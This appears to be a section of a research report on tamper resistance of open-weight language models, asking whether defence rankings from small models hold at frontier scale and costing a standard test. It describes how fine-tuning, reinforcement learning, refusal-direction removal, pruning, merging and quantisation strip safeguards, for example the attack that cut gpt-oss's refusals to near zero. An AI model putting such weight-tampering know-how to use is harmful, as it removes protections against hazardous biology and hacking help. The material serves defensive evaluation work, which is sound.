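The best-known argument for a size effect is that models tend to spring back towards what they learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency elasticity and derives it from data compression.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a token costs −log₂ p bits to encode if the model gave it probability p. A token predicted at 50% costs 1 bit, and one predicted at 1% costs about 6.6. Training a model on several datasets is therefore like finding one code for all of them. In Ji and colleagues' simplified account, the code assigns each possible continuation an average of its frequencies in the datasets, weighted by their sizes:

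p = (p₁·|D₁| + p₂·|D₂| + p₃·|D₃|) / (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

D₁ is the pretraining data, D₂ the safety training data and D₃ the data used for later fine-tuning. D₁ is so large that it dominates the average. Ji and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the data, adding a little D₃ worsens the compression of D₂ faster than that of D₁, by a factor of roughly

k = |D₁| / |D₂|

With 10 trillion tokens of pretraining and 1 billion of safety training, k, the ratio of pretraining data to safety-training data, is 10,000. The paper compares the two datasets to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the weak spring, which represents safety training, much further than the stiff one, which represents pretraining.

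The proof treats the model as if it had learned from all three datasets together, but a real attacker trains on D₃ alone, after the other two, which should give D₃ far more influence than its size suggests. N doesn't appear in the result, so the proof doesn't show that model size itself has an effect. Larger models could still be more elastic if developers pretrain them on more text without adding safety data in proportion.

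Ji and colleagues tested elasticity in two ways. In the first, they fine-tuned Llama models in three stages and saved a checkpoint after each. In all 27 comparisons, training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the earlier checkpoints' answers may have been easier to predict. The gap was wider for Llama-2-13B than for Llama-2-7B in only four of nine comparisons, so this test shows no sign of a size effect.

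Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, safety dropped more steeply at first in the larger ones and then declined more slowly. TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining showed the same pattern.

But larger models also learn faster from any data, including unsafe examples. A steep drop in safety after training on unsafe examples could therefore come from a pull back towards pretraining or from quick learning of the attacker's data. Neutral data is a better test because it contains no unsafe examples to learn from.

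### Does elasticity protect what pretraining put there?

Elasticity would help undo a safeguard added after pretraining, such as refusal training, TAR or RMU, but it would protect one built into pretraining, because fine-tuning would then have to overcome what the model learned in pretraining. If elasticity grows with model size, pretraining defences should become more resistant relative to later ones, and a ranking from small models could reverse.

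In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both implications on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They pretrained four versions on data that differed in its writing about AI. About 1% of one version's data consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. Before any post-training, that version chose the misaligned action in 9% of test scenarios, compared with 45% for the version trained on ordinary data. All four versions then went through the same post-training.

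Tice and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on about 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Elasticity predicts that the models would drift back towards their behaviour at the end of pretraining, but they generally kept their post-trained behaviour. With all the post-training data counted as D₂, k was about 140, so the drift should have been easy to see if the theory describes this kind of training.

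Tice and colleagues also found no consistent evidence that elasticity protects models. When they fine-tuned the models on narrowly harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, all four became broadly misaligned. No pretraining mix consistently helped, including the one depicting well-behaved AI systems. These results concern dispositions rather than hazardous knowledge, and they come from one model size, so elasticity might still grow with size or matter more for knowledge. Document filtering, which is also part of pretraining, provides a partial check on knowledge. Undoing it didn't take more tokens on Glarou and Jaggi's larger models.

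The best time to add safety data may be later than the start of pretraining. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) measured how well safety survived harmless fine-tuning on maths. With ordinary sampling, safety survived best when the data was introduced after 20% or 60% of pretraining. With SafeBeam, a safety-oriented decoding method, it survived best when the data was included from the start.

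Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a different account of the rebound, in which it depends on the model's current behaviour and not directly on the size of its pretraining data. In their simplest case, the rebound force is

F = −q · Σ aᵢ² + (1 − q) · Σ bᵢ²

where q is the probability that the model will give a safe reply, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next token in safe and unsafe replies. A negative F pushes the model away from safety. The sums of squares are large when a few tokens take most of the probability. Suppose q is 0.9 and unsafe replies choose among 100 equally likely tokens. If safe replies choose between only two, F is about −0.45. If they also choose among 100, F is −0.008.

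Stock refusals should therefore be fragile. Huang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B lost safety faster after training on fixed refusal templates than after training on varied replies, even when the later fine-tuning data was harmless. Models trained to be misaligned also recovered quickly on benign data. Models that had trained longer on one behaviour relearned it faster later, even when the researchers matched their starting scores. A pull towards pretraining wouldn't explain this effect on its own, but it could help explain why unlearned knowledge returns so quickly.

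Huang and colleagues didn't compare models of different sizes within a family. If their account is right, a refusal defence's rank depends partly on how varied its safety data is, and a developer can change that data without changing the method.

### Separating wanted from unwanted knowledge

Glarou and Jaggi suggest that DETER's lead grows with model size because larger models separate medical knowledge from other knowledge earlier in training. While the two share internal features, suppressing medical knowledge also damages knowledge of biology. Once they separate, training can suppress medical knowledge alone. A larger model would spend more of its pretraining in that state, so suppression from the start would be more effective, while filtering would not benefit.

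One prediction is that a larger model should lose less resistance when suppression starts early. Suppression from the beginning of pretraining gave 83% as much resistance as suppression starting 60% of the way through at 113 million parameters, 60% as much at 224 million and 85% as much at 521 million, which shows little sign of a trend. The damage to biology fits the prediction better, since the advantage of an early start grew with each increase in model size. But Glarou and Jaggi haven't examined the models' internal representations, where the separation would have to appear.

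Separation also can't be enough. A model should be most separated at the end of pretraining, yet applying the same suppression then added almost no resistance at 521 million parameters. The ordinary training between suppression steps seems to matter too, perhaps because it rebuilds useful features without the medical ones.

Glarou and Jaggi note that if a developer suppresses a subject without filtering it from the training data, a large model might have enough capacity to satisfy the suppression objective and still keep the knowledge. They tried suppression without filtering only at 113 million parameters, where it still made relearning harder. DETER's advantage could therefore depend on a good filter, and more so as models grow.

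### Why families of the same size differ

One possible reason two models of the same size, 8 billion parameters, respond differently to the same defence is that they had different amounts of pretraining. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) shows that the longer a model is pretrained, the more the same fine-tuning or random change to its weights damages its predictions. This could make safeguards more fragile, but it could also make the attacked model less useful. Self-destruction defences, which are designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model, might then look better on heavily pretrained models, while defences designed to preserve refusals might not benefit.

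Developers also differ in what they include in pretraining. Huang and colleagues left Qwen3-8B's base model out of their safety tests because it already showed the effects of safety training. A defence added to that model builds on an existing safeguard, which another developer's base model may lack.

The safety-training method can matter more than how safe a model looks before tampering. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes to train four models to be safe. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations then raised harmfulness scores from 0.09 to 0.83 in one of these models and from 0.08 to 0.91 in another. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had Meta's safety training, stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. *aiXamine* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary safety tests without tampering. One way of further training Qwen2.5-14B improved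 its resistance to adversarial prompts, while another sharply reduced it.

Attacking every model with the same learning rate can also create false differences between families. Aghajanyan and colleagues had to search for a suitable rate for each model because the best values varied so widely. Tirumala and colleagues found that larger models were less sensitive to the learning rate, so this error is probably worst on the small models used for most rankings. The choice of rate can also affect defences unequally, because those that simulate an attacker do so at particular learning rates.

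### When the cheapest attack changes

More than one of these mechanisms can act on a single model, and how they combine affects what we can predict from small models. Canale considers a developer who must correct several problems, each with a cost that follows its own power law. The fastest-growing cost eventually dominates the total, so a curve fitted to small models underestimates how steeply the total will rise.

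For an attacker the error runs in the opposite direction, because one successful attack is enough. The time needed to undo a defence is the time the fastest available attack takes, and at large enough sizes that will be the attack whose time grows most slowly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fine-tuning past defence A takes 10·√N hours of computation, with N in billions of parameters, while removing its refusal direction takes 40 hours at any size. Defence B takes 9·√N hours to undo by fine-tuning, and no other attack works on it. At 8 billion parameters, A takes 28 hours to undo and B takes 25. Up to that size both times grow at the same rate, so a tester would see what looks like a common shift and a stable ranking. At 70 billion, A takes 40 hours and B takes 75, so the ranking has reversed.

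## Testing frontier-size open-weight releases

If the attack that needs the fewest resources can change as models grow, a ranking from small models needs at least one check on a model as large as those developers release. Developers rarely publish such checks. Casper and colleagues looked for them in their review of open problems, which covered the technical reports of ten model families from 2025, one from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads. Six reports mentioned curating training data for safety, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. Only OpenAI reported a tampering test, for gpt-oss. The download figures date from October 2025, and developers may have run tests they did not report.

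Outsiders have attacked some large models directly. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, 2026) reports that tampering removed most but not all of the refusals of a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters. Tampering had a similar effect on the undefended 32- and 70-billion-parameter models in TamperBench.

### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 in two sizes, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train an existing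 one much further.

The attacks used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well. One version rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. It cut refusals to nearly 0% with only light tuning of the settings, and the model kept its general ability. Two other versions were also meant to make the model more skilled, one in biology with a web browser and one in hacking contests.

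Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of OpenAI's closed model o3 and the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

In OpenAI's own biology tests, the attacked gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on tacit laboratory knowledge and scored below it on the other three tests. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models, though its lead was often within the noise. In four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Most of the improvement came from no longer refusing and from using the browser. On one set of long-form questions, for example, the released model scored 0 because it refused,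 while the attacked version beat the expert baseline of about 20%. The attacked version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

Training on 264 hacking challenges achieved much less. Scores on professional-level contests rose slightly, but within the margin of error. o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss, and none of the models broke into any of five simulated networks without hints. The attack had no refusals to remove because the original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks.

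Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss added little risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. They didn't attack the other open-weight models, so they underestimated what those models could do after tampering. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine their conclusion. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level.

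The study estimates the most that a well-funded attacker could get out of gpt-oss. It doesn't report how many tokens the attacks used or how much a less intensive attack would have achieved, so its results can't be used to place gpt-oss in a ranking by recovery effort. Wallace and colleagues also attacked only the larger model. Running the same attacks on the 20-billion-parameter version would have given results for two model sizes from one developer, which are still rare.

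### Filtering in gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biology and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To test whether this worked, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss and o4-mini to stop refusing and compared them. o4-mini is a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data was not cut in this way. gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so the cuts had no visible effect.

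Casper and colleagues cite this as a case where filtering was ineffective. The result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtering held up well at 6.9 billion parameters, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove all the dangerous documents. A model trained on half of a large biology collection can still learn a lot of biology. The two OpenAI models may also differ in ways besides their biology data, which could hide a small effect of filtering.

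Wallace and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that an attacker might also gain little by training gpt-oss on the biology text filtered out of its training data. They didn't test this, and they list such training as one way an attacker might do better than they did. The experiment would have measured relearning in a model of about 120 billion parameters.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the largest published example of data removal. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the increase to security material in the mid-training data, which is used after general pretraining, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both before releasing the weights and kept the general coding tasks.

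Moonshot measured the effect with an in-house test in which the model writes working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The removal therefore eliminated 9.5 of the 57.2 percentage points that K3.1 Pro would otherwise have gained over K3, or about a sixth.

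This shows that a developer can remove data when training a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters and measure the effect. But neither Maier nor Constantin reports a test of how much training would restore the lost skill. There is also less reason to expect the loss to last here than in the small-model experiments. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* explains that K3.1 Pro is a post-trained version of K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned in pretraining. The small models that best resisted relearning had their data filtered from the start of pretraining.

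Moonshot could run a good relearning test with little extra work because it has both filtered and unfiltered versions of the model. It could fine-tune the released version on security data and count the tokens needed to match the unfiltered version's 90.5%. Few other developers have such a clear target, since most never train an unfiltered version of a large model.

Even a durable safeguard on K3.1 Pro might not matter much to an attacker. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model, scored 85.7% on the same test. Someone who wanted more hacking skill than K3.1 Pro offers could try V4.1-Flash before paying to retrain K3.1 Pro.

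### Tests by government institutes

Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 and reported their results a week after its launch in July, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32% on a test of exploit development, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

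The assessment reports no tampering with the weights. In cybersecurity, as with gpt-oss, tampering would have had little refusal to remove, because Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on the simulated network. A tampering test could still have shown whether further training would raise the model's skill, as Wallace and colleagues tried to do.

Tamper resistance can be hard for outsiders to test before a model's weights are public, because they can't change the weights of a hosted model by sending it prompts. Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 and published the weights on July 26, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). The two institutes published their findings on July 23, three days before the weights were public, after running only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. To test tamper resistance before release, an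 institute needs either an early copy of the weights or a developer willing to run the attacks for it. Anyone can run the tests once the weights are public, but that is too late to stop the release.

### A standard test

A better test than the existing comparisons would start with models of several sizes from each of at least two families, so that testers could tell a trend with size from a peculiarity of one developer's models. Four sizes would be enough to fit a curve and check its shape. Testers would apply the same defences at every size and tune each defence separately for each model.

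Researchers may not have to train these ladders themselves. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes an open-source family with models of 0.9, 3.7, 7, 32 and 375 billion parameters, and its developers have already run the same 88 safety tasks on all of them. The family also includes a mixture-of-experts model with 36 billion parameters, about 4 billion of them active, which could help show whether total or active parameters matter more for tampering. Under attack, it should behave like the 32-billion-parameter model if total parameters matter more, or like the 3.7-billion-parameter model if active parameters do. Differences in training could affect the results, but the comparison would be much cleaner than one between Llama-3-8B and Kimi K3.1 Pro.

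The attacks would also need retuning for each model, as in TamperBench, and should cover more than fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues list other changes that can weaken safeguards, including pruning (deleting some weights), merging two models, and quantisation (storing each weight with fewer bits). They note that researchers have not yet tested tamper-resistant training against adversarial use of these changes. Quantisation matters especially for the largest models, since many users can run them only in compressed form.

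Casper and colleagues also point out that nobody knows which attacks a test can safely leave out. A ladder would help identify them, because an attack that is weaker than a similar one at every size adds little. But testers should keep at least one attack of each class for the largest model, even if that class worked poorly on small ones, in case it becomes the attack that takes the least effort.

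The number of times to repeat each search depends on the smallest gap the test has to detect. With the noise that Young estimated and the same threshold of two standard deviations, one search per defence can detect a gap of 26 points, three can detect 15, and seven can detect 10. Young's estimate comes from removing refusal directions, and fine-tuning may be more or less noisy. Testers should publish the worst result for each defence as well as the average.

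One safety test is probably not enough. Hossain and colleagues found that increases in StrongREJECT scores correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety tests. Relying on a single capability test seems safer. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on each of four other capability tests also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases.

Testers should report the attack budget both in tokens and as a share of pretraining. Ten million tokens is 0.01% of the pretraining text of a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the same attack is less than a millionth of its pretraining. Matching the small model's 0.01% would take 1.55 billion tokens. Testers could search for the best settings with 10-million-token attacks and then run each attack once at the larger budget, although the best settings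 for a short attack may not be best for a long one.

They should also report how much distinct data the attack used and how hard it was to obtain. Casper and colleagues observe that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that it is unclear whether finding the training data would hinder an attacker.

The last stage is to test three versions of the largest model: one with the defence that won on the small models, one with the defence that is gaining on it fastest as models grow, and one with no defence. Testing only the winner would show whether it still works, but not whether a rival had overtaken it. Finding the two defences in the same order is weak evidence by itself, so testers should also check whether the gap between them is close to what the ladder's curves predicted.

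### What the test would cost

Training takes about 6 operations per active parameter per token. Suppose a tester runs eight fine-tuning attacks with 40 trials each, as in TamperBench, and uses 10 million tokens per trial, which is 3.2 billion tokens in all. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the computation is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (3.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations

A modern GPU might manage 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the search takes about 384,000 seconds, or 107 GPU-hours. The table gives estimates for larger models under the same assumptions. The last column gives the number of 80-gigabyte GPUs needed just to hold the model during full fine-tuning, assuming a typical 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser state.

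| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Attack search (GPU-hours) | GPUs to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8 | 8 | 107 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 32 | 427 | 200 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1,000 | 49 | 653 | 200 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1,100 | 55 | 733 | 220 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 | 104 | 1,387 | 560 |

At an assumed $3 per GPU-hour, the search on Kimi K3.1 Pro would cost about $4,200. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who could afford more than 200 such searches. Memory is the bigger obstacle, because it depends on total parameters. The search would need 560 GPUs at once, which few academic groups can get, even for an afternoon. LoRA would greatly reduce the memory needed, since the frozen weights would fit on 70 GPUs at 16 bits per parameter. But a test that used only LoRA would miss attacks that change every weight.

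These figures are optimistic for the largest models. When hundreds of GPUs share a model, they spend part of their time waiting for one another, and mixture-of-experts models often use GPUs less efficiently than dense models do. Even if the search took five times as long, it would still be a tiny expense for a company that can train such a model.

Evaluation also requires computation. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, a third as many as training on one. If each trial ends with 1,000 questions and the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and answer for each, it generates 10 million tokens, which adds a third to the computation. GPUs usually generate text less efficiently than they train on it, so evaluating a model that reasons at length could take longer than attacking it.

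The full test is still affordable for a developer or a government. It would cover two model families at about 1, 4, 7 and 32 billion parameters, with four defences and an undefended copy of each model. Running three searches on every copy would take about 17,600 GPU-hours. Testing two defences and an undefended copy of a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro, again with three searches each, would add about 12,500. The total of roughly 30,000 GPU-hours would cost about $90,000 at the same price per GPU-hour, excluding evaluation and applying the defences. A test of knowledge removal with the 305 million tokens per run used in *Deep Ignorance* would take about 30 times as much compute.

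Developers have a commercial reason to include benign fine-tuning in the test as well. Amazon (2026) promotes Ergo partly as a model that customers can adapt with their own data. Many of those customers will want to know whether their training could accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

### Why filtering still depends on small models

A developer can apply refusal training, TAR or unlearning to a copy of a finished model, attack the copy, and go back to the saved weights if the defence fails. Small models can help narrow the options, but the developer can make the final choice by testing the large model directly.

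The developer can't retry a pretraining filter this way. On the same assumptions about GPU speed, pretraining a model like Kimi K2 takes about 2.1 million GPU-hours, roughly 4,800 times as much as the attack search in the table. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run. Comparing filters is therefore practical only on small models, whether or not the rankings transfer perfectly.

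At 100 tokens per parameter, pretraining models of 1, 4 and 7 billion parameters takes about 27,500 GPU-hours in total. Adding a 32-billion-parameter model would take another 427,000, because the model and its training text both grow. A developer could therefore compare many data filters on models of up to 7 billion parameters, but very few on larger ones.

Experiments on small models already favour filtering over later unlearning, but they show much less clearly how strict the filter has to be. Casper and colleagues list as an open problem whether larger models need more extensive filtering. If they do, even the best filter tested on small models could be too weak for a large one.

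A ladder of three model sizes could measure this directly. At each size, researchers would train one model without a filter and three with filters that let through 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the target documents, then find the weakest filter that still made relearning slow. If that was the 10% filter at 1 billion parameters but the 1% filter at 7 billion, it would be a clear warning to filter larger models more strictly. Training all twelve models would take about 110,000 GPU-hours, around 5% of the pretraining run for a model like Kimi K2. The filtered topic would probably have to be a harmless stand-in such as medicine, as in Rathi and Radford's experiments.

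The developer could also attack the large model before its pretraining ends. Developers routinely save checkpoints during a run, and a relearning test on one from the first tenth would take very little compute. A partly trained model may relearn at a different speed from the finished one, so the developer would need to compare the checkpoint with small-model checkpoints from the same point in training. If it relearned much faster than expected from the small models, the developer could stop and fix the filter after losing about 200,000 GPU-hours instead of 2 million.
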